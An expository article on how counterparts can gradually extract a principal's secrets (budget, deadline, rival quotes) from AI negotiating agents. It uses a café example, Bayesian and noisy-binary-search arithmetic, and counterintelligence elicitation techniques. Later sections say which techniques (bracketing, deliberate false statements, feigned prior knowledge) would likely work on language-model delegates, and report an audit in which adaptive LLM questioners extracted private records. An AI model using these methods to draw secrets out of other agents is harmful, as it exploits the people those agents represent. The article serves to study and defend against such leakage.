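# Gradual extraction of a principal's secrets from AI negotiating agents

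## What an AI agent must keep private when it bargains

An AI negotiating agent is a program that bargains for a person or firm, called the *principal*. The agent itself is called the *delegate*, and the other party, which may be a human or another AI agent, is the *counterpart*. Today the delegate usually runs on a large language model, a system that reads and writes ordinary text, so it can negotiate by email, chat or phone. Some agents buy, some sell, and some dispute phone bills.

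To bargain well, a delegate needs facts that its principal would not tell the counterpart: how much money the principal has, how soon it needs a deal, and what happens if the talks fail. A counterpart that learned these facts could ask for more. It can learn them gradually, without asking for them, by combining small pieces of evidence from what the delegate says and does over one or more conversations. Each piece is a *partial disclosure*, a message or act that makes some values of a secret more likely without stating the secret.

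### What each side is hiding

For example, a café opens in 12 days and has no espresso machine. The owner tells an AI agent to buy a particular refurbished model from a dealer for at most $8,400. The owner also has one quote from a rival dealer, $9,100 for the same model. The first dealer spent $6,000 to get and repair its machine. That dealer does not know the café's budget, its opening date or the rival's quote, and the agent does not know the dealer's cost.

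A party's *reservation price* is the worst price it would still accept. The café would pay at most $8,400, and the dealer would take no less than $6,000 if no other customer is waiting. Any price between these two, in the *bargaining zone*, leaves both sides better off than no deal. The width of the zone, $2,400, is the *surplus* that the sale creates and the two sides must divide. At a price *p*, the café gains 8,400 − *p* and the dealer gains *p* − 6,000. These shares always add up to 2,400, so each dollar added to the price moves a dollar of surplus from the café to the dealer.

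An even split puts the price at $7,200 and gives each side $1,200. The two sides may not settle on that price, but it is a useful baseline for measuring what a secret is worth. A dealer that knows the café will pay up to $8,400 can hold out for a price just under that, which takes up to $1,200 more from the café than the even split would. Likewise, a café that knows the dealer will accept as little as $6,000 can hold out for a price just above that.

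The *outside option* is what a party gets if this negotiation fails. A good one improves the reservation price, because nobody pays $8,400 for a machine that a shop across town sells for $8,000. The café has a poor one, because the rival's quote is $700 more than the owner has authorised. If the talks fail, either the café opens without a machine or the owner finds more money. The delegate may still want to mention that a rival quote exists, since competition tends to bring prices down, but it should keep the amount private. A dealer that hears "$9,100" knows it can charge anything below that without being undercut.

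The café's deadline means that delay hurts only the café, though it doesn't change either end of the bargaining zone. A dealer that knows the opening date can reply slowly and make its last offer when the café has no time left to look elsewhere.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave almost exactly this structure to pairs of language models. They compiled a list of 100 real products (cars, electronics and real estate) and had one model try to buy them from another. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent saw the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent saw the budget. The rules forbade any deal below the cost or above the budget, though some agents broke them. Zhu and colleagues describe the game as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. That is true of the price once both sides want to trade, but not of the choice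 between a deal and no deal. This makes secrecy awkward for a delegate, which has to protect its limit and still reach an agreement.

### A conversation about paperwork and delivery

Suppose the dealer asks outright for the most the café will pay. An agent told to keep the budget private can easily decide to refuse. The dealer is plainly asking for the secret, and refusals are normal in business and don't end the talks. For this case, Zhu and colleagues instructed their buyer's agent not to reveal its budget "unless necessary".

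A more patient dealer never asks for the delegate's limits directly. It starts with a question about paperwork, asking whether a purchase over $8,000 would need the owner's signature. The delegate truthfully replies that it can approve the purchase itself. The dealer then mentions a version with a built-in grinder for $8,900, and the delegate says that this is more than it can spend. When the dealer offers the plain machine with installation for $8,500, the delegate says that this is slightly over. The dealer adds that standard delivery takes three weeks, and the delegate asks for something faster because three weeks would be too late.

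The dealer supplied every number in that exchange, and the delegate answered as a polite buyer would, without stating a budget or a date. But a dealer that takes those answers at face value can infer that the café's limit is between $8,000 and $8,500, probably nearer the top because of the word "slightly", and that the café has less than 21 days. It can then quote $8,300 and expect the delegate to accept, in which case the café would pay $1,100 more than at the even split.

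The dealer cannot be certain of any of this. A buyer with $10,000 to spend might also call $8,500 slightly too much in the hope of a discount, and experienced sellers allow for that. The answer about the signature is probably better evidence, since few buyers would see it as a bargaining move and think to distort it. This uncertainty is why partial disclosure is defined in terms of values becoming more likely. The counterpart needs only an estimate good enough to set a price, and the arithmetic of narrowing shows that very few answers can provide one.

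A delegate that refused the direct question and answered the other four would have followed the exact wording of its instruction. A stricter instruction might have prevented one or two of those answers, but it is hard to write one that prevents all four and still lets the café arrange delivery.

### Why the delegate cannot just say nothing

An agent that said nothing would keep the café's budget secret, but the café wouldn't get the machine. At an even split, the deal is worth $1,200 to the café. If the dealer learns the budget, the café can lose at most that same $1,200 relative to an even split. An agent that protects the secret by never reaching a deal therefore costs the café as much as the worst leak would.

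A buyer cannot bargain without saying what it needs. The dealer must know which model the café wants, what electrical supply it has and when the machine has to arrive. If the agent will not say that three weeks is too late, the machine may arrive after the opening. Offers and refusals also reveal information. A first bid of $6,800 shows that the café will pay at least that much, and a refusal of $8,900 suggests that its limit is lower. The procedure in Zhu and colleagues' experiments made such disclosure unavoidable, because it required the buyer's agent to begin by expressing interest in the product and making a first offer.

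Giving a reason for a refusal helps the other side improve its offer more than a bare "no" does. If the delegate says "no, we already own a grinder," the dealer can drop the grinder and lower the price. Some disclosures also increase the total gain from the deal. If the dealer has a van passing the café next week, a delegate that admits to being in a hurry may get early delivery for free, but the dealer also learns that it can hold out.

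*When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a Business Times column about living with an AI agent, gives an everyday example of partial disclosure. The agent had found a cheaper plan from the columnist's own internet provider, and it offered to phone the company and "ask for the retention team", the staff whose job is to keep customers from leaving. Asking for this team gets a customer to the people who can offer a discount, but it also unavoidably reveals to the provider that the customer is thinking about leaving and might stay for less money.

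Some private facts can be kept from an agent. The agent in the column was Muse, which Meta launched in the United States in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes secure storage that lets the agent use a password without seeing it, and a one-time card number that hides the real one from the shop. An agent that never sees a password cannot be talked into repeating it. A budget is harder to hide from the agent, because the agent must compare every offer with it. A separate program could hold the figure and tell the agent only whether an offer is acceptable. The agent could then never state the figure, but the other side could still estimate it from the offers the agent accepted and rejected.

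### Agents already at work

Products that can bargain for their users already exist, though public sources document what they can do much better than how often people use them to bargain. Muse is the largest consumer example. According to Meta, it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill. It asks for permission before it sends an email or makes a purchase. It also remembers details that a person mentioned only once, so it may hold far more information than the user thought to give it for a particular deal.

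Muse has since begun to phone businesses for paying subscribers, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026). Meta says Muse has more than 10 million users, but that figure does not measure negotiations, and many of the calls are about appointments and reservations. Even for those calls, Muse finds the right business and number and then chooses which details to give whoever answers, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*.

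The other party may well be an AI agent too. WhatsApp Business advertises a Meta Business Agent that answers a firm's customers, qualifies leads and closes sales, so one company now supplies agents to both buyers and sellers. Pactum, which sells negotiation software to large buyers, has more than 50 enterprise customers by its own figures, including Walmart, and says that Honeywell has run over 2,500 autonomous negotiations with its software. But some retailers would rather keep shopping agents off their sites, as Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) discusses, and Tom's Guide notes that many firms hang up on Muse.

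The fullest account of AI agents bargaining over real goods on people's behalf is *Project Deal* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It describes a one-week marketplace in the company's San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers went into each agent's system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation starts. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in a Slack channel, using free-form language with no fixed protocol and no human approval. Anthropic adds that it does not think people should deploy such agents this way. In the version of the market that employees honored by bringing in the goods and swapping them, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

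These delegates held the same kind of fact as the café's delegate. The interviews covered what people would pay, and Anthropic's statistical notes refer to sellers' minimum acceptable prices, which are reservation prices. The trial also suggests how wide a bargaining zone can be. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and varied which model represented whom. In one run, a broken folding bike sold for $65. In another, where a smaller and weaker model did the selling, the same seller sold it to the same buyer for $38. If both agents kept to their limits each time, the zone was at least $27 wide, and the principals' money depended on where in it the agents settled.

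Participants did not seem to notice such differences. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 on average and the weaker model's 4.06. Anthropic was comparing models, not testing whether agents kept secrets, and its participants were volunteers trading with colleagues in a market not designed to be especially competitive. Still, the result is relevant to the café. An owner who pays $8,300 gets a machine on time and within budget, and has no obvious reason to suspect that $7,200 was possible.

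In Anthropic's *Project Swap*, a follow-up from September 2026, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books themselves so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood them. An agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. The obvious remedy is to tell agents more, and the pressure to do so will probably grow. That is harmless enough for someone choosing a summer read, but a café owner who does the same will give the agent the budget, the opening date and the rival's quote before bargaining starts.

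## How partial answers narrow down a secret

The dealer in the café example estimated the café's budget from a few remarks about price. How accurate such an estimate can be depends on what the dealer believed beforehand and how much each answer changes that belief. Suppose the dealer has only a general knowledge of the market and thinks a buyer's limit for this model is equally likely to be anything from $5,000 to $10,000. This starting belief is its *prior*. After each answer, the dealer has a revised belief, the *posterior*, which becomes the prior for the next answer.

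### Bayes' rule

The dealer revises its probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible limit by the chance that a buyer with that limit would have given this answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a series of answers, it multiplies by one such chance per answer. This shortcut assumes that the answers are independent of each other once the secret is fixed, as Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) note in *From Prompts to Posteriors*.

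Suppose the dealer mentions $8,750 and the delegate replies, "That's getting a bit high." Three quarters of the possible limits are below $8,750, so the odds are 3 to 1 that the café can't pay it. The dealer guesses that 60% of buyers who can't pay would answer this way (the rest would refuse flatly), and that 30% of buyers who can pay would say the same in the hope of a discount. A buyer who can't pay is therefore twice as likely to give this reply, which doubles the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. Another independent hint of the same strength raises the probability to 92%, and a third raises it to 96%, even though none of these remarks rules out any possible limit.

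A truthful "yes" or "no" works the same way, except that the chance of getting that answer under each possible limit is either 1 or 0. Limits that fit the answer keep their weight, and the others are permanently ruled out.

### Six answers, six bits

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) measures information by the logarithm of the number of equally likely possibilities. In base 2, the unit is the *bit*. An answer that halves the possibilities carries one bit, and an answer that leaves a quarter of them carries two. Six bits are enough to pick one interval out of 64, because 2⁶ = 64.

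A dealer that always asks about the midpoint of what remains gets one bit from each truthful answer. Computer scientists call this *binary search*. With the café's true limit at $8,400, it runs as follows:

| Price the dealer asks about | Answer | Interval that remains | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | yes | $7,500 to $10,000 | $2,500 |
| $8,750 | no | $7,500 to $8,750 | $1,250 |
| $8,125 | yes | $8,125 to $8,750 | $625 |
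| $8,437.50 | no | $8,125 to $8,437.50 | $312.50 |
| $8,281.25 | yes | $8,281.25 to $8,437.50 | $156.25 |
| $8,359.38 | yes | $8,359.38 to $8,437.50 | about $78 |

The bottom of the interval is the highest price that the dealer can quote without risking a refusal. After three answers, that price is $8,125. It would cost the café $925 more than the even split, out of a possible loss of $1,200. The next three answers add only $234, so a real dealer has little reason to ask about a price as odd as $8,359.38.

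A question yields less when the dealer can predict the answer. Under the same prior, 90% of buyers would say yes to $5,500, so that "yes" carries only 0.15 bits. *Expected information gain* is how much a question reduces uncertainty on average across its possible answers. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has a language model propose several questions, estimates the expected information gain of each and asks the one with the highest estimate. The paper gives an example from the game 20 Questions, in which the target is a famous person. Asking whether the person is European gains about 0.80 bits, because the candidates split evenly and the answer for each is clear. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal gains 0.01 bits, because even someone who knew the person's identity could hardly predict the answer. Across the 20 Questions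 tests, the system raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the same models to ask questions.

A counterpart that is a language model also has to keep track of the answers. Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, often proposed candidates that earlier answers had ruled out. More recent models do much better with the right tools. Filbry and colleagues tested models on guessing animals and on classifying invented proteins from a series of experiments. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the exact posterior when a formula for it existed, and those that could also run code came close when none did. These tests involved no bargaining, but a budget is a simpler unknown than a protein with several interacting properties.

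### What each kind of answer contributes

Few sellers would read out a list of six prices. In ordinary conversation, the dealer gets several kinds of evidence, and each changes the dealer's belief differently.

A *range* cuts the prior at both ends. If the delegate says that the owner has set aside eight to nine thousand dollars, it rules out four fifths of the possible values. That reveals 2.3 bits, more than two yes/no answers, though a delegate might offer the range as a polite compromise between refusing and giving the figure. If it later describes the budget as "seven and a half to eight and a half," the dealer can narrow the budget to the overlap, $8,000 to $8,500, which is a tenth of the original spread.

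A *comparison* gives an inequality. A buyer who prefers product A at price *a* to product B at price *b* must value A above B by at least *a* − *b*. If the café would rather pay $300 more for a longer warranty, the dealer learns that the warranty is worth at least $300 to the café, but not what the machine is worth. A comparison reveals more when the two products are identical, because then only the prices differ. Suppose the dealer asks whether its machine at $8,800 would be better value than the café's other quote for the same model. A truthful "yes" means that the other quote is above $8,800. If the delegate truthfully answers "no" to the same question at $9,200, the dealer knows that the secret quote, which is $9,100, lies between two prices the dealer chose.

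A *hypothetical* tests a threshold under a condition. "If delivery were free, would $8,200 work?" sounds like an attempt to design a package. A "yes" leaves only limits from $8,200 to $10,000, or 36% of the prior, so it carries about 1.5 bits. The dealer gains this information even though it has not offered free delivery and the delegate has not agreed to buy. But if delivery normally costs $150 and comes out of the same budget, the answer supports a price of only $8,050 for the machine alone.

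A *hedged answer* makes some values of the secret more likely and others less likely without ruling any out. The remark that $8,750 was "getting a bit high" reduced the dealer's uncertainty about whether the café could pay that price by about a fifth of a bit. The amount depends on how differently buyers with high and low limits talk. A delegate that called every price a bit high, whatever its budget, would reveal nothing by saying so. *Elicitation* is the practice of leading a conversation toward such answers without arousing suspicion.

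### When some answers are wrong

The six-question search relies on correct answers, but negotiators bluff, misunderstand and guess. If each of the delegate's answers has an independent 0.1 probability of being wrong, the dealer loses almost half the information, rather than a tenth, because it does not know which answers are wrong.

Shannon illustrated the effect of errors with a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles one in a hundred. The receiver gets 919 bits a second, not 990, because it would need the other 81 of the 1,000 to locate the errors. If half the symbols were wrong, the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin. In general, an answer that is wrong with probability *p* carries 1 − H(*p*) bits, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.1 that is about 0.53 bits, so the dealer needs about 11 questions (6 / 0.53) to collect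 six bits.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Bits per answer | Questions for six bits, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 207 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |

These are ideal figures, and being nearly certain of the result takes more questions. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański proved in *Noisy (Binary) Searching* that an algorithm can find one of *n* equally likely values, with a failure probability of at most δ, using an average of at most (log₂ *n* + log₂(1/δ) + 3) / (1 − H(*p*)) questions. For 64 intervals, 10% errors and 95% certainty, this limit is about 25 questions.

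The dealer also has to change its method. If it runs the ordinary search with these unreliable answers, it ends in the right interval only 53% of the time (0.9⁶), because one wrong "no" at $7,500 permanently confines it to the lower half. It could instead ask each question five times and use the majority answer, which takes 30 questions and succeeds about 95% of the time.

*Noisy binary search* needs fewer questions. The dealer assigns a probability to every possible limit and lowers it for limits that conflict with an answer, but never to zero. After a "yes" at $7,500, the dealer assigns 90% probability to limits above that price and 10% to those below. It next asks about the median, the price with half the probability on each side, which is $8,611. If the delegate says no, the probability that the limit is between $7,500 and $8,611 becomes 72%, with 18% on lower values and 10% on higher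 ones. The dealer then asks about the new median, about $7,994. If the first "yes" was a mistake, later answers can still raise the probability of the lower values.

This way of choosing questions comes from communication engineering. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) credits it to Horstein, who imagined a sender transmitting a number over an unreliable line while seeing exactly what the receiver got. *Twenty questions with noise* reports that asking at the median is the best policy when "yes" and "no" answers are equally error-prone. In *An Interval Estimation Problem for Controlled Observations*, Burnashev and Zigangirov (1974) studied how to estimate an unknown number between 0 and 1 from measurements whose results depend on which side of the measuring point the number lies. Dereniowski and colleagues note that algorithm researchers overlooked this work for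 decades, probably because it was available only in Russian until very recently.

A related problem in mathematics is the *Rényi–Ulam game*. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) traces it to two independent proposals. In 1961 Alfréd Rényi described a guessing game in which a given percentage of the answers are wrong. In 1976 Stanisław Ulam asked how many questions it would take to find a number between one and a million if the person answering could lie once or twice.

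A short counting argument limits how few questions can identify one of *n* numbers when one lie is allowed. With *q* questions, each number can produce *q* + 1 sequences of answers, because the answers may all be honest or the lie may fall in any of *q* places. Two numbers must never produce the same sequence, and only 2^*q* sequences exist, so *n*(*q* + 1) cannot exceed 2^*q*. For even *n*, the smallest *q* that satisfies this is enough. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof that covers Ulam's case of a million values. Allowing one lie raises the number of questions needed from 6 to 10 for 64 values, and from 20 to 25 for a million. For a million values, Pelc reports 29 questions for two lies and 33 for three. When the number of lies is large, each additional lie requires only about three more questions.

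Some of these strategies use questions that no seller could ask, such as whether the number belongs to some scattered set. Rivest, Meyer and colleagues showed in *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures* that, on a continuous scale, questions of the form "is it at most this much?" do as well as arbitrary yes/no questions. With ten such questions and at most one lie, the café's $5,000 range shrinks to about $54 in total, possibly split into separate intervals.

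A delegate that is occasionally vague only slows the dealer down. If it dodges half the questions at random and answers the rest truthfully, the dealer needs about 12 questions on average instead of six. Dodging only the questions about prices close to the limit is worse, because the dodges then show where the limit is.

A real buyer probably makes errors more often at some prices than at others. *Noisy binary search and its applications* (Karp and Kleinberg, 2007) models a row of coins whose chance of landing heads rises from one end to the other, much as a buyer's reluctance grows steadily with the price. Such a buyer answers reliably when the price is very low or very high, but almost at random when it is near the limit. The dealer can therefore quickly locate the limit to within a few hundred dollars. Narrowing it to within fifty takes many more questions, but the dealer usually doesn't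 need that precision.

The delegate could stop the search completely only by answering almost at random, which would also prevent the dealer from finding an acceptable offer. Database designers who deliberately add random error, as in *differential privacy*, must limit the total number of queries for the same reason.

### One secret as evidence for another

The dealer can learn about the café's budget from answers about delivery as well as money, because the café's secrets depend on each other.

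Suppose the dealer knows of two other sellers. An importer charges $7,800 and takes three weeks to deliver, and a local shop charges about $9,000 and delivers in days. A buyer who can wait has no reason to pay much more than $7,800. When the delegate says that three weeks would be too late, the dealer can rule out the importer and infer that the café's best outside option costs about $9,000, or $1,200 more.

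This changes the estimate of the budget too. The following invented figures describe 100 earlier buyers of similar machines:

| | Limit under $8,000 | Limit of $8,000 or more | All buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could wait three weeks | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Could not wait | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| All buyers | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Before the remark about delivery, the dealer puts the chance of a limit of $8,000 or more at 40%. After it, only the "could not wait" row applies, and the chance rises to 28 out of 40, or 70%. The dealer can also infer urgency from the price. If the delegate agrees to $8,000 without mentioning a date, the chance that the café is in a hurry rises from 40% to 70%.

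Even a vague remark about delivery can change the estimate of a buyer's limit. Suppose 90% of buyers who could not wait would remark that "sooner would be better," and so would 30% of those who could. Out of the 100 buyers, 54 would say it, and about 29 of those have a limit of $8,000 or more, so the remark raises the chance of a high limit from 40% to 53%. The protein task that Filbry and colleagues built has the same structure. Each experiment measures a hidden attribute, and the solver works out the protein's class by averaging over the values that the attribute could have.

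Measured in bits, the firm answer about delivery seems to reveal little. The dealer's uncertainty about whether the limit reaches $8,000 falls only from 0.97 to 0.88 bits, because a 70% probability is still far from certain. But the dealer now thinks the limit probably does reach $8,000, and may ask for $8,300 instead of the $7,800 it had planned. Researchers also use other measures of leakage, partly because an answer that removes little uncertainty can still change the dealer's offer.

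An owner who tells the delegate to protect the budget might not think of the opening date as a financial secret at all.

Linked evidence can also mislead the dealer. The delegate might say that three weeks is too late and later ask about express shipping, both because of the same opening date. A dealer that treats these remarks as independent evidence multiplies the odds of a high budget by 3.5 twice and arrives at a probability of 89%, when the table supports only 70%.

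### Where the method breaks down

This arithmetic depends on the dealer's prior, which may be a bad one. Suppose the dealer is sure that no café would pay more than $7,500 for a used machine, and spreads its prior over $5,000 to $7,500. The delegate truthfully says yes to all six questions, and the dealer settles on $7,461 to $7,500, about $900 too low. Further answers cannot correct this, because a limit that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever it is multiplied by. An alert dealer would notice that six yeses in a row had only a 1 in 64 chance under its own assumptions, and would widen the range. A language model in the dealer's place may well start with too narrow a prior. Choudhury and colleagues found that models typically put far too much confidence in a few possibilities, so they made their system gather a varied set of candidates and weight them equally.

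The dealer also needs to know how the delegate chooses its answers. Pelc notes that a responder who can lie without restriction gives the questioner no information, so every version of the game limits the lies. A delegate could refuse every price above $7,300 regardless of its real limit. A dealer that believed the refusals would put the budget near $7,300, and one that recognised the policy would learn nothing from them. The policy hides the café's limit, but the café may lose a good deal. If the dealer had spent $7,600 on the machine instead of $6,000, it would reject $7,300 and lose a buyer who could have paid $8,400.

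Repeating a question helps only if the errors are independent. If the owner has told the delegate to give its budget as $7,500, it will probably give that figure all five times, and the majority vote will confirm a false answer. Pelc describes a version of the game for permanent faults of this kind, in which the questioner may not repeat a question because repeating it would produce the same wrong answer. With at most one lie and more than three possible values, this ban does not increase the number of questions needed. The dealer would have to approach the budget indirectly, by asking about the warranty or the delivery date.

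Finally, the secret may change during the talks. Suppose the delegate truthfully refuses $8,500 on Monday, then accepts $8,700 on Thursday after the owner borrows another $600. If the dealer has been cutting its interval after every answer, it now has no possible limit left, because no single number fits both replies. It can recover after a few more answers if it instead keeps a little probability on every value. It should also give older answers less weight as the opening date approaches.

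## Questioning techniques that draw out partial answers

The dealer can narrow down the buyer's budget only while the delegate keeps answering. A delegate who noticed this happening would probably stop, so a careful questioner disguises the purpose of the questions. Counter-intelligence agencies have described how people do this, mainly to warn employees who hold secrets.

The FBI (2015) warns that elicitation of this kind can happen in person, by phone or in writing. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which deals with security at American defence contractors, gives similar advice. Its *Elicitation* (2021) adds that an adversary can get what it wants by collecting pieces of unclassified information over a long period and combining them, which is called *aggregation*.

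### Five techniques and the answers they produce

The FBI lists 21 techniques that exploit ordinary habits, such as politeness, the wish to seem well informed and the tendency to underestimate what information is worth to someone else. Five matter most for bargaining.

*Bracketing* means offering a low and a high figure so that the other person will say where the true one falls. In the FBI's example, someone guesses that a rate will rise to between $5 and $15 and hears that it will probably be around $7. Most people know how to refuse a request for a number, but adjusting someone else's estimate may not feel like disclosure. DCSA's sample answers are vaguer, placing the value at the high end of the range or a little above it, but they are still useful. Suppose the dealer, who thinks any limit from $5,000 to $10,000 is equally likely, remarks that cafés usually set aside $7,000 to $9,000 for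 a machine. A truthful "yes" gives the dealer 1.3 bits of information. If the delegate adds "toward the top," the range shrinks to $8,000 to $9,000 and the total rises to 2.3 bits.

A *deliberate false statement* invites a correction. The correction reveals at least the direction of the error and often the true value, because "no, that's wrong" sounds rude without a reason. DCSA describes the technique as a variant of criticism, in which the questioner criticizes a project and its staff defend it with details. If the dealer remarks that the café surely won't open before spring, a delegate that corrects him reveals the deadline.

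A dealer can learn about a buyer's budget by stating a false figure, even if the buyer's agent doesn't correct it. The agent has a reason to correct an overestimate but not an underestimate. If the agent has just corrected the dealer about the model number and then doesn't dispute a budget of "about $7,000", the dealer can take the silence as a hint that the true budget is no lower.

*Feigned prior knowledge* makes secrecy seem pointless. The questioner talks as if the fact were already known, or refers to a real or invented report so that the other person thinks the information is public. The other person then confirms the fact, or denies it and adds something. If the dealer names one of ten equally likely figures for the rival's quote, a "yes" reveals 3.3 bits of information and a bare "no" only 0.15, so the dealer needs either a good guess or a talkative delegate. In tests of longer conversations,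 confirmation questions were the most revealing type of turn.

In *give-and-take*, the questioner volunteers something that sounds confidential, whether or not it is true, and the listener feels obliged to reciprocate, usually with a fact of the same kind. In one of the FBI's examples, the questioner admits how inaccurate their company's sensors are and asks whether the other firm's are any better, so an answer reveals how the two compare. This is hard for a delegate to guard against because honest negotiators also trade information. A dealer that mentions its van's route next week may be trying to learn the opening date or may just be offering free delivery.

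*Flattery* exploits the tendency to say more when praised. The questioner isn't seeking a particular value, so the information gained is hard to measure in bits. Praise produces longer answers with details that nobody asked for, and the questioner sorts through them afterwards. Even blatantly insincere praise that its target sees through improves cooperation and liking, according to *The A to Z of Information Elicitation* from CREST, a British centre for security research.

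A questioner can combine these techniques with ways of disguising the subject. The FBI describes moving from a broad topic to the sensitive one and back out, and asking about one matter to learn about another. A question about who caters a party, for example, may be meant to reveal how outside vendors get into a building. The dealer's question about the owner's signature was indirect in the same way.

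### The Scharff experiments

The agencies' guides give advice but no measurements. Psychologists have tested a related method, the *Scharff technique*, named after Hanns Scharff, who interrogated captured Allied airmen for the German air force in the Second World War. According to Granhag's *The Scharff technique for eliciting human intelligence*, Scharff never used coercion. He studied how his prisoners tried to resist questioning and adapted to it, and he was especially good at obtaining small pieces of information by making claims instead of asking questions.

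Researchers have reduced his method to five tactics. The interviewer is friendly, does not press for information, gives the impression of already knowing most of the story, offers claims for the source to confirm or deny, and treats anything new as unimportant. In *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter-interrogation strategies*, Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues explain that the technique works by influencing how much the source thinks the interviewer already knows. A source who believes the interviewer has the facts sees little harm in discussing them. Oleszkiewicz (2016) describes the interviewer as using known information to steer the source toward unknown information.

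In a typical experiment, participants learn some facts about a terrorist attack and play a source who must reveal neither too much nor too little. May, Granhag and Oleszkiewicz, in *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique*, did this by phone with 90 people. A delegate is in a similar position, since it also has to cooperate enough to get something done. Researchers usually compare the Scharff technique with the Direct Approach, a mixture of open and direct questions. They measure how much new information the interviewer gained and how much the sources think they gave.

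Results are mixed on whether the Scharff technique draws out more information than the Direct Approach. In *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and Kleinman put 180 participants into groups of three and then interviewed each person alone. The two methods produced equal amounts of new information. In *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing* (2017), each source went through three interviews, and the Scharff technique produced significantly more information in total than the Direct Approach.

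The techniques differ more consistently in how much sources think they revealed. In the experiment with groups of three, sources in the Scharff condition underestimated how much new information they had contributed, while those who faced direct questions overestimated it. The repeated interviews showed the same pattern, although the underestimation was not statistically significant. Oleszkiewicz's doctoral thesis, *Eliciting human intelligence*, reports that Scharff sources consistently underestimated their contribution and found it harder to tell what the interviewer wanted to know.

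In another experiment, with 119 participants, interviewers who made only correct claims gained more new information than those who mixed correct and incorrect claims, and more than those who used the Direct Approach. Making a false claim to invite a correction may undermine the interviewer's pretence of already knowing the story, at least when the same person tries both techniques.

The participants were all playing a role, so they had less to lose than a real informant or a café owner. The underestimation still matters for anyone who supervises a negotiator, because an employee who says "I didn't tell them anything" after a friendly call may be sincere but wrong. These experiments on people cannot show whether an AI delegate would make the same mistake, which depends on how well it can foresee what others will infer.

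The method is also teachable. In *Eliciting information from human sources*, Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2017) trained half of 64 experienced Norwegian police handlers to use it. If an instructor can explain it to police officers, a counterpart can presumably write it into the instructions for its AI agent.

### What should carry over to language models

Developers train language models to be accurate and helpful, and the models learn from human writing, in which people answer questions and correct each other. Unlike a human negotiator, a model doesn't have a career to boast about or get tired by the end of a long call.

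The deliberate false statement seems the technique most likely to work on an AI delegate. Correcting a user's mistake is normally good behaviour, so the delegate has to recognise that it should not correct mistakes about its principal's private affairs. Bracketing also seems likely to work on AI as it does on people, because it doesn't depend on vanity or social discomfort. The question is clear and has an obvious helpful answer, and a delegate told not to reveal the budget may not realise that saying "toward the top" of a range reveals it. Feigned prior knowledge should work whenever a delegate can't check what the counterpart knows, which is most of the time in a chat with a stranger.

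The case for give-and-take is weaker. A model has no obligation to return a favour, though it may have learned from its training text that people answer one confidence with another. The case for flattery seems weaker still. The nearest evidence concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to go along with the user. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which a follow-up question designed to trigger sycophancy made models leak more. This is only indirect support, because going along with a user who objects is different from revealing more to one who pays compliments.

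Limited memory can also weaken a model's defenses, much as fatigue weakens a person's. To save space, some agents keep only recent messages in full and summarize the rest. The agent that Das and colleagues tested kept the last five exchanges. An agent built this way may no longer have the exact words of an earlier hint when it decides whether another one is safe.

### An audit with an adaptive questioner

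Das and colleagues had one language model question another, which acted as someone's delegate. The delegate ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, an openly available model from 2024. In one scenario, it represented a hospital and answered an insurer's questions about a claim. In the other, it arranged a job interview for someone whose calendar it could read. The researchers gave it a list of what it could share and told it to put protecting private information ahead of being helpful.

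The questioner planned before writing each message. One version listed smaller goals and worked through them, while another planned only its next move. Both adapted to the delegate's answers and kept the conversation plausible for the task. Das and colleagues ran each version against the records of 20 people per scenario, for up to 100 turns. They compared both with an earlier multi-turn attacker and a single-turn attacker that was allowed 100 attempts but kept no information between them.

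| Secret | Two adaptive questioners | Earlier multi-turn attacker | Single-turn attacker, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family medical history | 65% and 75% | 55% | 15% |
| Confidential meetings | 35% and 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Other job interviews | 55% and 55% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages show how many of the 20 people had their secret revealed. Persistence alone achieved little, since 100 separate attempts obtained the family history of only three patients. The best adaptive questioner obtained it for 15, four more than the earlier multi-turn attacker, but that is too small a difference to put much weight on. In the calendar scenario, though, both older attackers failed completely, so someone who had tested the delegate only with those would have judged it safe.

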